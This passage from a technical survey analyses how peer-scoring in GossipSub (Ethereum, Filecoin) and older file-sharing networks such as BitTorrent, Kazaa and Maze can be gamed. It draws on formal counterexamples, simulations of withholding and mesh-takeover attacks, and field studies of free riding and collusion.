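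As printed, Kumar and colleagues' inequality sets the penalty at 24.7/T per starved topic. That is 8.2 points with three subnets, but their own example has 25. Since 24.7 is about a third of 75, it probably already includes the topic weight, and the inequality then divides by the number of subnets a second time. This would understate the penalty for starving a topic.

"Starving" a subnet here means keeping the counter at 1 when the threshold is 2, which leaves a shortfall of 1. Complete silence leaves a shortfall of 2, and the penalty is four times as large because the shortfall is squared. The next table gives the limits for both kinds of withholding, with the shortfall penalised twice, as in the model, and once, as in the Go code.

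| Conduct in the starved subnets | Penalty counted | Fewest subnets needed to starve one | Limit with 64 subnets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the threshold | Twice | 3 | 23 |
| Half the threshold | Once | 2 | 40 |
| Complete silence | Twice | 9 | 7 |
| Complete silence | Once | 5 | 14 |

These figures apply when the other 2022 settings stay fixed as the number of subnets grows and both peers take part in every subnet. A peer that shares only a few topics with its neighbour has fewer places to earn bonuses. However, an attacker that serves the aggregate topic well can starve more subnets (34 of 64 under the first row's assumptions).

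The aggregate topic is the easiest one to withhold messages on. A peer that forwards nothing there loses less than six points, even with the double penalty, so a peer with only three subnets can do this and keep its score well above zero.

### Losses hidden by the topic cap

Property 2 fails because of the topic cap, which is 32.72 in Kumar and colleagues' tables (but 37.72 in one place in their text). A peer that does well everywhere earns much more than the cap.

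| Topic | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 22.21 | 6.21 |
| Aggregate | 13.83 | 13.83 |
| Subnet 1 | 7.80 | 7.80 |
| Subnet 2 | 7.80 | 7.80 |
| Subnet 3 | 7.78 | 7.78 |
| Sum | 59.42 | 43.42 |
| After the cap | 32.72 | 32.72 |

Between the two columns, the peer's first-delivery counter for blocks drops from 194 to 3 and its mesh delivery counter drops from 200 to 10, but its overall score doesn't change.

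These numbers don't quite fit Property 2, though, which is about bad-behaviour counters getting worse. No delivery threshold in these settings exceeds 10, so a counter of 10 leaves no shortfall and brings no penalty. The block score falls only because the first-delivery counter, which tracks good behaviour, earns the peer a smaller bonus. The ACL2s definition is looser than the property's wording, since it subtracts an amount from the mesh delivery counter without checking whether a shortfall results.

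The same settings do violate the property as worded. Suppose the peer instead lets its aggregate deliveries fall from 230 to 1, which is 9 below the threshold, and loses its first-delivery bonus for aggregates. Its aggregate score drops from 13.83 to −2.75 and the sum from 59.42 to 42.84. The sum is still above the cap, so the peer's overall score stays at 32.72.

The cap damages the ranking of neighbours, because a neighbour that serves every topic ties with one that has nearly stopped serving the aggregate topic. In the designers' tests, this ranking protected delivery better than the cut-off at zero did. The cap never saves a peer from pruning, because a capped score is positive.

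Kumar and colleagues advise against caps for this reason. Filecoin sets none, so Property 2 doesn't fail there in this way. But Ethereum's cap limits how far good service can offset the global penalties, such as the one for sharing an internet address. One connection beyond the allowed number from the same address subtracts 35.11 points, slightly more than the cap, so a peer with no other points goes negative however well it performs in its topics. Without the cap, the peer in the first column would keep a score of about 24. An attacker running many identities on one machine could then offset the shared-address penalty with good deliveries.

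A better remedy might be to cap each topic separately, or to set the cap above any score a peer can earn through honest service. Kumar and colleagues' sample configuration, which passes all four properties, contains caps. It also has a weight of −1,000 for delivery shortfalls and a topic weight of 0.5, so a single missing message lowers the score by at least 500 points. None of the four properties requires that an honest peer on a slow line stay in the mesh, and under these settings it probably wouldn't.

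### From counterexamples to attacks

A counterexample is a snapshot of one peer's counters, and a real network might never reach it. Kumar and colleagues therefore also generated sequences of events that lead to such a state. In their 2022 simulation, three peers shared all five topics. During a warm-up, every peer delivered at least ten messages per topic in each heartbeat interval. One peer then dropped to one message below the threshold in subnet 2 and behaved normally elsewhere. Its score for subnet 2 soon turned negative, but its overall score remained positive and the observing peer never pruned it.

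In 2023 Kumar and colleagues repeated the exercise on the measured connections of three Ethereum test networks, Ropsten, Goerli and Rinkeby, which had between 446 and 1,355 nodes. A finite run alone could not refute Property 1, since the property only requires that a score falls *eventually*. But after the first heartbeat at the victim, the state of the network was the same at every later heartbeat, which they checked by running the simulations for 100,000 events. This supports an argument by induction that a violation in the repeating state occurs forever.

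They then combined several attackers. The code that Kumar, von Hippel and colleagues published contains simulations of three outcomes:

- **Blocking.** An attacker stops forwarding in chosen topics to one neighbour and keeps a positive score with that neighbour.
- **Eclipse.** Attackers fill a victim's meshes in the chosen topics and cut off its supply there, while its other topics run normally.
- **Partition.** Attackers occupy the connections between two parts of the network, so messages in the chosen topics don't cross.

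These simulations begin with the attackers already in the victim's meshes. They show that the score would not remove such attackers, but they do not test how hard it is to get into the meshes.

Kumar and colleagues calculate that if four of a peer's eight mesh neighbours in a subnet deliver half of what they should, mesh deliveries fall to 25% below the expected minimum used in scoring. But most deliveries in a mesh are duplicates, and the other four neighbours may still supply every message. The peer loses messages only if the attackers control nearly all of its routes and GossipSub's other defences, such as gossip, also fail to deliver them. This is consistent with the testbed, where every message arrived although some attackers kept positive scores.

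In another simulation, 1,000 misbehaving peers never forwarded anything and still got the highest possible score from all their neighbours. Kumar and colleagues had deliberately chosen bad settings, with large rewards for time in the mesh and tiny penalties. The result shows how poor a score function an application can choose in GossipSub, and has little bearing on Ethereum.

### Why Filecoin passes

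Filecoin's settings differ from Ethereum's most in how they treat under-delivery.

| Setting | Ethereum blocks | Ethereum aggregate | Ethereum subnets | Filecoin blocks | Filecoin messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic weight | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| First deliveries | 1 | 0.128 | 0.95 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Delivery shortfall | −0.717 | −0.064 | −37.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Invalid messages | −140.45 | −140.45 | −4,544 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
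| Topic cap | 32.72 | 32.72 | 32.72 | none | none |

Filecoin sets the delivery threshold to zero, and no counter can fall below zero, so no peer ever has a shortfall. Filecoin's settings therefore trivially satisfy the part of Property 2 that requires a larger shortfall to lower the score. Even a higher threshold would produce no penalty, because the penalty's weight is also zero.

Property 1 is not an obstacle either, because it applies only to a peer whose score in some topic stays at zero or below. In Filecoin, a silent mesh member still collects its bonus for time in the mesh, and nothing offsets this, so its topic score is positive.

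The problem is arguably worse in Filecoin than in Ethereum. A Filecoin peer can sit in every mesh, forward nothing, and keep a positive score, while an Ethereum peer has to serve some topics to keep a positive score while withholding messages on others. The Filecoin peer still ranks below neighbours that deliver messages first, so an overfull mesh will tend to drop it.

Kumar and colleagues point out this weakness. They note that Filecoin passes only by using values that the written specification forbids, and that these values leave it unable to penalise under-delivery. Filecoin's developers told them that this is why it relies on defences in the application. The GossipSub developers later agreed to allow zero weights.

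All four properties relate the score to its own counters and settings, not to whether messages arrive. If an application removes a counter from the score, or sets a threshold so low that the counter never registers a fault, the properties become easier to satisfy. The same limit applies to Ethereum. Neighbour B in the worked example, which forwards just enough to stay at the threshold, has a positive topic score and no shortfall, so it violates none of the properties. To show that messages arrive, a proof of all four properties would need a further claim linking the counters to delivery, for instance that any peer forwarding less than some share of the available messages always ends up with a shortfall.

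### How far the results carry over to real networks

The refutation of Property 1 for these settings is about as certain as a result can be, since anyone can check the sum by hand. It applies to networks of any size because the score depends only on one neighbour's counters. Whether a particular live network is vulnerable depends on further facts that can't be determined from the model.

Kumar and colleagues adapted the Ethereum settings from a copy of Prysm, one of the programs that run Ethereum's consensus layer. Other programs may use different values, as the report to Immunefi on Nimbus shows. Ethereum's peers therefore don't all apply the same score function, and an attacker could face a stricter or more lenient one depending on which program its neighbour runs.

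The simulated traffic also differs from Ethereum's. The simulated peers delivered ten messages per topic in each heartbeat interval, whereas Ethereum produces one block every 12 seconds. To reach the 22 points in the counterexample, an attacker needs a high first-delivery counter for blocks. Slower traffic makes that counter harder to raise, especially when honest neighbours compete to deliver first. The model also assumes that every message arrives intact, which makes proofs easier but leaves out the ordinary losses that make it hard to set a strict delivery threshold in practice.

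Kumar and colleagues also found that the specification and the Go code differ in when the delivery penalty starts to apply and in how often a peer updates it. These differences could change how quickly a score falls, but they don't affect the basic weakness, because in both versions a peer adds up the topic scores before deciding whether to prune. Kumar and colleagues generally followed the specification, except that they allowed zero weights so that they could model Filecoin.

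Kumar and colleagues reported their findings to Protocol Labs and the Ethereum Foundation before publishing, and both agreed with the results. They noted that networks could fall back on flooding until a fix was ready, if they accepted the extra traffic. The Ethereum Foundation began work on a patch and notified the teams behind the main Ethereum programs. In 2023 the GossipSub developers were still working on a fix.

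The flaw is also listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities run by MITRE, a US non-profit. The entry, *CVE-2022-47547* (2022), describes a peer that keeps a positive score in Ethereum while forwarding none of a topic's messages. In April 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment to the entry, with a medium severity of 5.3 out of 10 and no known exploitation. CISA rated the effect on availability as "none", even though the flaw lets peers withhold messages.

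## Simulations of attacks on peer scoring

Researchers simulated scores of this kind, and listed ways around them, twenty years before GossipSub 1.1. *Mitigating Routing Misbehavior in Mobile Ad Hoc Networks* (Marti, Giuli and colleagues, 2000) studied radio networks in which packets of data hop from device to device. Each device runs a "watchdog" program that listens to check whether its neighbours forward the packets it hands them, and reports those that fail too often. A second program chooses routes that avoid the reported devices. In a simulation of 50 moving devices, 40% of which dropped every packet they had agreed to forward, the two programs raised throughput by 17% under moderate movement and 27% under constant movement, but roughly doubled routing traffic's share of all transmissions. The paper lists six ways the watchdog can fail. A collision can garble what the watchdog hears,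 or garble the packet at the next device without the watchdog noticing. A misbehaving device can transmit loudly enough for the watchdog but too quietly for the next device, accuse others falsely, cooperate with an accomplice further along the route, or drop packets slowly enough to stay under the watchdog's threshold, as neighbour B does in the worked example. Even with no misbehaving devices, the watchdog made an average of 39 false accusations per run under moderate movement and 111 under constant movement, though these barely affected delivery.

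Kumar and colleagues proved that a peer can withhold messages and keep a positive score, but a proof about one peer's score doesn't show how many messages a network would lose. In October 2026, Li, Albrecht and colleagues simulated GossipSub with attackers that drop some of their messages (*On the Robustness of Gossip Protocols in Modern Blockchains*). In November 2026, Li, Paramonov and Vonlanthen calculated how far attackers with faster connections could take over GossipSub's meshes (*Attacking P2P Networks*). They also simulated an attack on DOG, a protocol that has no peer score.

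| | Li, Albrecht and colleagues: GossipSub | Li, Paramonov and Vonlanthen: GossipSub | Li, Paramonov and Vonlanthen: DOG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | SimBlock, a blockchain network simulator | Calculation of travel times, with no messages sent | Shadow, which runs real programs on a simulated network |
| Size | 50 to 5,000 nodes | 1,000 honest nodes | 40 nodes |
| Attackers | A third of all nodes in the dropping test | 1 to 100 extra machines | One machine with several identities |
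| Score terms | P1, P2, P3, P3b | P2 calculated; P1 and P3 only discussed | None |
| What attackers aim for | Dropping a fixed share of messages | Delivering first | Keeping the number of duplicates high |
| Result measured | Share of nodes reached, and delay | Share of peers that attackers could surround | Routes that still work |

Neither paper ran GossipSub with its score switched off, so the results don't isolate what the score contributes to delivery.

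### Attackers that drop up to half the messages

SimBlock moves messages between simulated nodes using delays and bandwidths measured on Bitcoin. Li, Albrecht and colleagues compared their version with block arrival times that real Ethereum nodes recorded in September 2026, and found a correlation of 0.95. This supports the accuracy of the simulated delays in ordinary traffic, but doesn't test the simulation of scores or attacks.

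The dropping test used the score settings and the rate of 120 messages a second from the designers' April 2020 testbed. A third of the nodes were hostile and dropped a fixed share of messages, from 10% to 50%. The score did not detect these attackers, even though they didn't monitor their own scores, because the April settings penalise only neighbours that forward almost nothing. A node that drops half the traffic still forwards 60 messages a second. The score did detect attackers that dropped everything, and their neighbours pruned them.

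The damage was small in absolute terms. Li, Albrecht and colleagues measure coverage, the number of honest nodes that receive a message divided by the number of all nodes. With a third of the nodes hostile, coverage can't exceed 67%. When attackers dropped every second message, the lowest coverage of a dropped message was 66% in a network of 100 nodes and 65% in one of 200. About one of the 67 honest nodes in the smaller network missed the message, and about four of the 134 in the larger one.

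Li, Albrecht and colleagues still count these as failures, because many blockchains need votes from just over two thirds of their participants to agree on a block. If a third are hostile, a vote can succeed only if practically every honest node takes part, and losing one can stop it. The same loss would matter much less with 20% attackers, since the honest nodes would have votes to spare. In larger networks, too, coverage often fell slightly below the required level.

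The closest comparison without a score is a random network in which each node has eight connections on average and sends every message to all of them. When attackers controlled the best-connected third of 1,000 nodes, coverage fell to 64.2%, so about 28 of the 670 honest nodes missed a message. The time to reach the last node rose from 1.5 to 3.1 seconds. GossipSub's delays hardly changed with the number of nodes or the share of attackers. With a third of the nodes hostile, GossipSub fell below the voting requirement once 20% of nodes kept leaving and rejoining, compared with 5% for the random network.

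However, Li, Albrecht and colleagues attribute that last advantage to gossip. They say the score mainly saves bandwidth, because honest peers stop sending data to neighbours that forward nothing. Spreading one 80-kilobyte message to 1,000 nodes took 337 megabytes in total without attackers and about 225 megabytes when a third of the nodes were hostile.

They conclude that a random network with at least 15 connections per node is a practical alternative, since it is simple to analyse and about as robust as the more complicated protocols. But without attackers, it used 685 megabytes for the same message, twice as much as GossipSub, whose designers had wanted to avoid that kind of bandwidth use.

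### Honest peers with negative scores

The same score settings did far more harm in a quiet network with no attackers. With one 80-kilobyte message every 100 seconds, coverage in networks of up to 200 nodes fell to nearly 10%. Honest peers gave each other negative scores and pruned each other, then did the same with other neighbours until they had no connections left. Larger networks did better only because the simulation ended before their nodes ran out of neighbours to try.

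The arithmetic shows why this was inevitable. The delivery penalty starts after a neighbour has spent a minute in the mesh, and in that minute it can deliver at most one message. Its delivery counter is then no higher than 1, against a threshold of 10. Even if it was the first to deliver that message, its score is about

```
0.0027 × 60 + 0.664 × 1 − 0.25 × (10 − 1)² = −19.4
```

before the topic weight, which doesn't change the sign. A perfect neighbour gets pruned.

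A second setting also works against honest peers. After the first delivery of a message, later copies count only if they arrive within 5 milliseconds of validation. This window may have suited the testbed, where every link had a delay of about 50 milliseconds. In the simulation, delays vary by region and large messages take time to send, so a copy from an honest peer can easily arrive too late to count.

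Coverage improved as traffic increased, and Li, Albrecht and colleagues report the best results above ten messages a second. The results at intermediate rates are hard to interpret because their table of settings caps the delivery counter at 2, while Vyzovitis and colleagues used a cap of 400 in April. The 2 may be a misprint. If the simulation did use it, no neighbour's counter could reach the threshold of 10, and every neighbour past its first minute had a constant penalty of 16 points that only frequent first deliveries could offset. That would exaggerate the harm at intermediate rates. The cap makes no difference at the lowest rate, because the counter never reaches the threshold with either value.

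These results show how important it is to match the threshold to the traffic. The April threshold is so low for 120 messages a second that attackers can drop almost every message and still meet it, and so high for one message every 100 seconds that nobody can meet it. A threshold defined as a share of the messages a peer receives would adjust to the traffic, but attackers who control most of a peer's mesh could then lower it by withholding messages together. Ethereum's programs use other settings, so these results don't show that Ethereum's honest peers are pruning each other.

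A network can also do without these terms. The OP Stack, software for building blockchains on top of Ethereum, is phasing out topic scores and leaves them off by default, according to *p2p peer scoring* in Optimism's documentation.

### Attackers that deliver first

In the dropping test, attackers only had to avoid penalties. Li, Paramonov and Vonlanthen consider attackers that try to get the highest scores in the mesh by earning a larger first-delivery bonus (P2) than honest neighbours. These attackers give excellent service until they start withholding messages.

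By default, a peer with too many mesh neighbours keeps the four with the highest scores. Suppose attackers hold four connections to a peer and together deliver a share α of its messages first. Each connection earns α/4 of the first deliveries, and all honest neighbours together earn 1 − α. The attackers are sure to take all four places if

```
α/4 > 1 − α,   so   α > 4/5
```

To have a 50% margin over any honest neighbour, they need α > 6/7.

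Li, Paramonov and Vonlanthen then calculated how many peers attackers could outcompete in this way. They placed 1,000 honest nodes and up to 100 attacking machines at random in a square and treated distance as delay. The attackers' private network covers any distance in 80% of the ordinary time. The estimate is cautious in that it counts a message as won only if the attackers' route is at least as fast as a straight line from sender to recipient, which no honest route can beat.

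With 100 attacking machines, about 40% of peers met the 4/5 condition and about 20% met the 6/7 condition. These shares don't depend on the number of honest nodes, so in the model the same 100 machines would affect 20% of a network ten times as large. The designers couldn't have found this weakness on their testbed because all its links were about equally fast.

The takeover can also spread. Once attackers surround a peer, its new messages pass through them first, which gives them an advantage with other peers. When Li, Paramonov and Vonlanthen included this effect, attackers eventually surrounded every peer in all 100 runs under the 4/5 condition and in about half of the runs under the 6/7 condition.

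These figures cover only the four places a peer fills by score. It fills others at random, and attackers with enough identities can eventually take those too. The rule that a peer keeps at least two connections it opened itself is a much better defence. Li, Paramonov and Vonlanthen show that if each peer chooses two such neighbours at random from the whole network, these connections alone almost certainly keep a large network connected. To get past this rule, attackers must also be part of the pool that peers choose from. With about 2% of that pool, they would have roughly a one in four chance of taking both places. Combined with the 20% figure, this suggests they could surround about 5% of peers, if the two chances are independent.

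After a takeover, the attackers only need to relay enough messages to keep their delivery counters at the threshold. They can withhold the rest without P3 detecting it, and P2 has already helped them displace their honest competitors. Li, Paramonov and Vonlanthen estimate that surrounding one peer takes under four minutes.

A real network would probably suffer less damage. The calculation leaves out gossip, through which a surrounded peer could still learn of missing messages and request them from neighbours outside its mesh. It assumes that messages originate evenly across the network and that attackers can cheaply obtain enough internet addresses to avoid the shared-address penalty. It also ignores the limit on P2. If traffic is heavy enough for honest neighbours to reach that limit too, attackers gain nothing by being first more often. Ethereum's topic cap has a similar effect, since a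 peer that serves many topics well can reach the cap without always delivering messages first.

### DOG, a protocol without a score

DOG (Dynamic Optimal Graph) spreads transactions in CometBFT, the software that blockchains in the Cosmos ecosystem use to reach agreement. Its developers at Informal Systems have been adapting it as an alternative to GossipSub, according to their post *Informal's ongoing experiments with p2p layers for Malachite*.

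GossipSub saves bandwidth by choosing a few good neighbours. In DOG, a node keeps all its neighbours and starts by flooding messages to them, then switches off individual routes that produce duplicates. A route is an instruction such as "pass messages from P on to T". If T has already received one of these messages from elsewhere, it can tell the sender, which then stops passing P's messages to T but still forwards messages from its other neighbours.

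To avoid switching off too many routes, each node checks the ratio of duplicate to new messages it receives, once a second by default. The target is about one duplicate per new message. If the ratio is higher, the node allows one more route to be switched off. If it is lower, the node asks a random neighbour to restore one.

The duplicate ratio is a proxy too, since DOG treats a high ratio as a sign that a node has more routes than it needs. Li, Paramonov and Vonlanthen found that an attacker can keep the ratio high by supplying the duplicates. Honest nodes then keep switching off routes between themselves and never request that any be restored. In their simulation of 40 nodes, the attack disabled every forwarding route, so a message reached only its sender's direct neighbours, about a fifth of the network on average.

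This attack needs only one machine, with five identities under the default settings, and no speed advantage, but the attacker must know which nodes are connected to each other. The attack is slow because each node allows at most one route to be switched off per second. A network of this size has roughly 2,400 routes, so disabling them one at a time would take at least 40 minutes, and longer in a larger network. Li, Paramonov and Vonlanthen assumed fixed connections, steady delays and no other traffic during the attack, though they expect the attack could work without most of these conditions. They found no direct fix that would leave DOG's method of switching off routes unchanged.

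DOG can lose messages even when every node is honest. Suppose nodes A, B, C, D and E form a ring, all links are equally fast, and the target is zero duplicates.

1. B sends a message. It travels both ways around the ring and reaches D and E at the same time. They send each other duplicates, so E stops passing A's messages to D, and D stops passing C's messages to E.
2. E sends a message. It reaches B and C at the same time, so B stops passing A's messages to C, and C stops passing D's messages to B.
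3. A sends a message. It reaches B and E, but neither passes it on, so C and D never receive it.

Li, Paramonov and Vonlanthen also construct a larger example for DOG's usual target of one duplicate per message. In it, the nodes that should ask for routes back receive no messages that would prompt them to.

### What simulation adds to proof

Simulation can measure how much damage an attack does, which Kumar and colleagues' proof does not establish. Under one set of conditions, the simulated dropping attack caused a loss of a few percent of honest nodes.

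Simulation can also reveal problems that arise only when many peers follow the same rule. The four properties that Kumar and colleagues tested concern one peer's view of another, and none of them forbids pruning an honest neighbour. In the quiet network, every prune was correct according to the score, but together they cut off most nodes. The spreading takeover is also a network effect, because each surrounded peer makes the next one easier to surround.

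A simulation in which an attack fails is weaker evidence than a proof because it covers only that attack. Li, Albrecht and colleagues tested attackers that drop up to half of all messages and attackers that drop all of them, but none in between. The April settings do not penalise most drop rates in that gap. The designers' testbed did include attackers that dropped 90% of messages, but none that tried to be faster than honest peers.

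A successful simulation shows that an attack is possible in the model, and its relevance to real networks depends on the model's assumptions. Researchers haven't always been careful about those assumptions. Kurkowski, Camp and Colagrosso (2005), in *MANET Simulation Studies*, surveyed the 2000 to 2005 proceedings of a conference on the kind of radio network that the watchdog was designed for, and found significant shortfalls in how researchers ran and reported their simulations. The code for both 2026 papers is public, so others can change the assumptions and repeat the experiments. A useful next test would simulate all of GossipSub, including gossip, with attackers that have faster connections, and count how many messages the surrounded peers miss.

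## Observation of running peer-to-peer networks

People in a running network find their own ways to raise a score, rather than following attacks chosen by a researcher as in a simulation. The best records of this come from file-sharing networks of the early 2000s, where ordinary users had a reason to game the score because a good one got them faster downloads. Records from GossipSub are more limited and mostly show whether and how Ethereum's programs used the score.

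### Kazaa's self-reported level

Kazaa, a popular file-sharing program, gave each user a participation level. Onyeyiri, a user of the programmers' forum CodeProject, explained that the level rose as others downloaded from a user, and that users with higher levels went ahead of those with lower ones. Each user's copy of Kazaa stored the level and reported it to others, so a user could change it without uploading anything. In December 2002, HITB's *NEW Kazaa 2.0.2 Participation level hack!* announced a tool that altered the running program in memory and could freeze the level so it never fell.

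*Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?* (Piatek, Isdal and colleagues, 2007) lists Kazaa's priorities among the failed attempts to stop free riding (using a network without contributing to it). Neither source counts the users who cheated. This trick doesn't work on GossipSub, because each peer calculates its neighbours' scores from its own observations.

### BitTorrent: free samples

BitTorrent also relies on direct observation. It splits a file into blocks, which peers in a group called a swarm trade with each other. A server called the tracker gives each newcomer a list of other peers, usually up to 50. Every ten seconds, a peer ranks its neighbours by how fast they have recently sent it data, and uploads to the fastest few. It also uploads to one or two neighbours picked at random, which lets newcomers get started and helps the peer find better partners. Seeds, which already have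 the whole file, upload without getting anything back.

The score here is a neighbour's recent upload rate, and the goal is that users contribute to the swarm. A client (the program that a user runs) can download from seeds and from peers that pick it at random without ever earning a good score. *Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap* (Locher, Moore and colleagues, 2006) presented a client called BitThief that downloads entire files without uploading any real data. It reached high download rates even in swarms without seeds. One of its programmers published the source code as ETH Zurich's *BitThief*, so others could run it. The idea of a selfish client was not new. Errata Security's *re: BitTyrant* (2007) reports that its writer had done something similar a couple of years earlier, and calls BitTorrent's enforcement easy to game.

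Sirivianos, Park and colleagues, in *Free-riding in BitTorrent Networks with the Large View Exploit*, measured a method very similar to BitThief's at almost the same time. Their client asked the tracker for more peers every 15 seconds, connected to all of them and uploaded nothing. Each extra neighbour gave it another chance to receive data without uploading. If every neighbour assigns one upload slot at random among 50 neighbours, a client with 50 neighbours gets one free slot on average, and a client with 250 gets five.

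This free-riding client ran next to an ordinary one in 15 public swarms and finished first in 12. The three exceptions were swarms of about 50 to 75 peers, where a list of 50 peers already covers most of the swarm. Each comparison ran only once, so any single result could be luck, but 12 out of 15 is hard to dismiss.

Sirivianos and colleagues then used PlanetLab, a research testbed of computers around the world, to find out what happens when many peers do this. About 300 peers, all with the same speed limits, downloaded a 12-megabyte file.

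| Share of free riders | Mean download time, free riders | Mean download time, ordinary peers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 741 s |
| 10% | 823 s | 872 s |
| 40% | 1,299 s | 1,290 s |
| 60% | 1,720 s | 1,581 s |

With 60% free riders, everyone's downloads took more than twice as long as in the honest swarm. Free riding no longer made downloads faster, but free riders were only 9% slower than ordinary peers and saved all their upload bandwidth. A 9% slowdown is a weak deterrent for someone whose internet provider charges for uploads. Sherman, Stavrou and colleagues also ran experiments on PlanetLab and found that such selfish behaviour can do serious damage.

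### BitTorrent: uploading just enough

BitTyrant, a client built by Piatek and colleagues, games the score itself. They had measured the upload capacity of BitTorrent users at about 300,000 internet addresses in April 2006, and used the results to model how neighbours respond to different upload rates. In the model, a peer that sends each partner 100 kilobytes a second could cut this to 15 and lose only about 1% of its chance of getting data back. A further cut to 10 would reduce that chance by roughly 40%. Much as with GossipSub's delivery threshold, a neighbour earns almost nothing for what it contributes above a certain level.

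BitTyrant looks for that level separately for each neighbour:

1. It estimates *u*, the upload rate that the neighbour requires before it sends data back, and *d*, the rate at which the neighbour then sends.
2. It ranks neighbours by *d*/*u* and uploads to them in that order until it runs out of upload capacity.
3. If a neighbour sends data back for three rounds, BitTyrant lowers *u* by 10%. If the neighbour doesn't respond, BitTyrant raises *u* by 20%.

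None of the attackers in GossipSub's testbed adapted in this way. Piatek and colleagues tested BitTyrant in 114 live swarms against Azureus, then the most popular client, with the same upload limit for both. BitTyrant was 1.72 times as fast in the median swarm and at least twice as fast in a quarter of the swarms. It helped little where the seeds were slow, because choosing different partners cannot speed up a swarm that is short of data.

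These live tests had one strategic client per swarm. To test swarms in which every peer was strategic, Piatek and colleagues used 350 computers on PlanetLab. The outcome depended on what peers did with the bandwidth they no longer needed to use.

When all peers ran BitTyrant but still gave away their spare capacity, downloads were faster than with the ordinary client, because peers with fast connections found enough partners sooner. Piatek and colleagues had expected the opposite. They then capped the fast peers' uploads at 100 kilobytes a second, the point beyond which uploading more hardly sped up their own downloads. The cap raised the average download time for a slow peer from 314 seconds to 733. For peers with exactly 100 kilobytes a second of capacity, download time rose from 108 seconds to 190.

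A strategic client isn't necessarily bad for the swarm. The harm came from peers that withheld whatever the score didn't reward. According to BitTyrant's website, the released version only tries to maximise speed and doesn't try to conserve upload bandwidth.

### How many users cheated

Observing running networks can help estimate how often people game a score. In *On the Impact of Practical P2P Incentive Mechanisms on User Behavior*, Anagnostakis, Harmantzis and colleagues (2006) followed more than 100,000 peers in about 1,000 BitTorrent swarms. Around 10% of peers uploaded almost nothing while downloading and left as soon as they had the file. The researchers thought these users were probably cheating, but they inferred this from traffic, and a user with a faulty upload connection could look the same. At least half of the users in each swarm uploaded about as much as they downloaded.

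They also followed about 3,000 users of eMule, where uploading to a peer earns credit that shortens the wait for that peer's files. About 75% of users took files out of their shared folder within an hour of downloading them, and 18% never removed any. Some may have removed files strategically, since users on message boards advised sharing only files that would attract peers with something useful to offer. But people also move files for ordinary reasons, such as freeing disk space.

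Piatek and colleagues attribute BitTorrent's success to most people using the software without modifying it. If they are right, the score deserves less credit for cooperation than it usually gets. Ethereum may benefit from the same habit, as long as most operators run one of a few standard programs without changing how it forwards messages. However, an attacker has no reason to leave the program unmodified.

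### Maze: trading points with friends

Maze, a file-sharing network run by researchers at Peking University, had a central server that logged every transfer, so researchers could look for users who worked together to raise their scores. Lian, Zhang and colleagues analysed about a month of these logs from early 2005, covering 161,000 users and 32 million transfers, in *An Empirical Study of Collusion Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System* (2007).

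Users earned points by uploading and spent them on downloads, and a higher balance moved their requests up the queue. An upload earned 1.5 points per megabyte. A download cost 1 point per megabyte for the first 100 megabytes of a file, 0.7 up to 400, 0.4 up to 800 and 0.1 after that. Maze's users had voted to make uploads worth more than downloads cost, to encourage sharing. For a file of 3,000 megabytes this gives:

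```
uploader earns    1.5 × 3,000 = 4,500
downloader pays   1 × 100 + 0.7 × 300 + 0.4 × 400 + 0.1 × 2,200 = 690
```

Two friends who send each other this file gain 3,810 points each, and they can repeat the exchange with the same file. One user, whom Lian and colleagues call Alice, uploaded a 3-gigabyte DVD image 29 times, which would have earned about 130,000 points.

Another method needed only one person with several accounts. A new account came with 4,096 points, enough for five downloads of that file. If all five came from the same main account, that account earned 22,500 points, and its owner could abandon the new one. Deducting as many points for a download as an upload earns would end the gain from swapping files, but a new account could still pass its starting points to the main one.

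Lian and colleagues looked for four patterns in the logs:

- **Repeated files.** On 148 links between users, the total traffic was more than ten times the amount of distinct data.
- **Closed pairs.** Of 28,000 pairs that had uploaded to each other, 73 sent more to each other than to everyone else combined.
- **Many accounts on few machines.** Some users' uploads went to as many as seven accounts per machine.
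- **Concentrated uploads.** Seven users had each uploaded more than 50 gigabytes, over 60% of it to a single machine.

They picked out 14 likely colluders and checked whether EigenTrust, a more sophisticated score, would have given them low scores. In EigenTrust, a user's reputation depends on the reputation of those who download from them, starting from a few trusted users. Many of the 14 still scored well. A colluder called Larry had uploaded 29.7 gigabytes, nearly all of it to partners, but a trusted user had also downloaded 734 kilobytes from him. That transfer moved Larry from 1,905th place to 334th. Wayne, an apparently honest user who had served 722 others, scored poorly because most of them were at his university, where users downloaded far more from outside than they sent out.

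The concentration of uploads on one machine was a better signal. It was high for all 14 suspects and low for the two honest local users the researchers checked. But measuring it requires knowing which accounts share a machine. Neither the points nor EigenTrust used that information, and the researchers could not identify machines reliably enough to use this test in the live system.

The Maze study shows that users raised their points without contributing to the wider community, but it doesn't measure how much longer honest users had to wait as a result. An earlier study by Yang and Zhang, *An Empirical Study of Free-Riding Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System*, found that Maze's points-based incentives were generally effective, although they encouraged selfish users to start again under new accounts.

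### Peer scoring in Ethereum's programs

It was at first unclear how many Ethereum programs used the score. *Eth2 networking call #6 (or #7?)* (Edgington, 2020) contains notes from a developers' meeting on 10 December 2020. Of the four main programs, Lighthouse and Nimbus used some form of scoring on the live network, and Teku used none. Nobody from Prysm was on the call to answer.

Lighthouse ran GossipSub's score alongside its own system and did not drop peers for a poor GossipSub score. Honest peers weren't losing many points, but the developers wondered whether the score helped against attacks. Most of the penalties they had seen so far came from software bugs. One idea was to tighten the parameters to find more bugs, which is a sensible use of the score, though not the one its designers intended. The participants also wanted to add scoring parameters to Ethereum's specification, which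 had none, and to test attack scenarios that matched Ethereum's needs.

ProbeLab, a team that measures peer-to-peer networks, later spent 3.5 hours recording how neighbours joined and left the meshes of one node on Holesky, an Ethereum test network. The node kept close to its target of eight mesh neighbours per topic and rarely fell below six, but 80% of its mesh connections lasted only seconds. The median connection lasted 524 seconds with peers running Nimbus, 20 with Lighthouse, 5 with Prysm and about 0.1 with Teku.

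Late in the trace, peaks in grafts and prunes rose from about 100 a minute to 700 or 800, mostly because other peers pruned the node and it grafted replacements. ProbeLab could not tell whether those peers had given the node low scores or had full meshes. The node also wasn't typical, because it accepted up to 500 connections and may have sent too many requests.

The delivery penalty starts only after a grace period, which was one minute in the designers' testbed. If Ethereum's programs used a similar period, most of these connections ended before this main penalty for withholding could apply.

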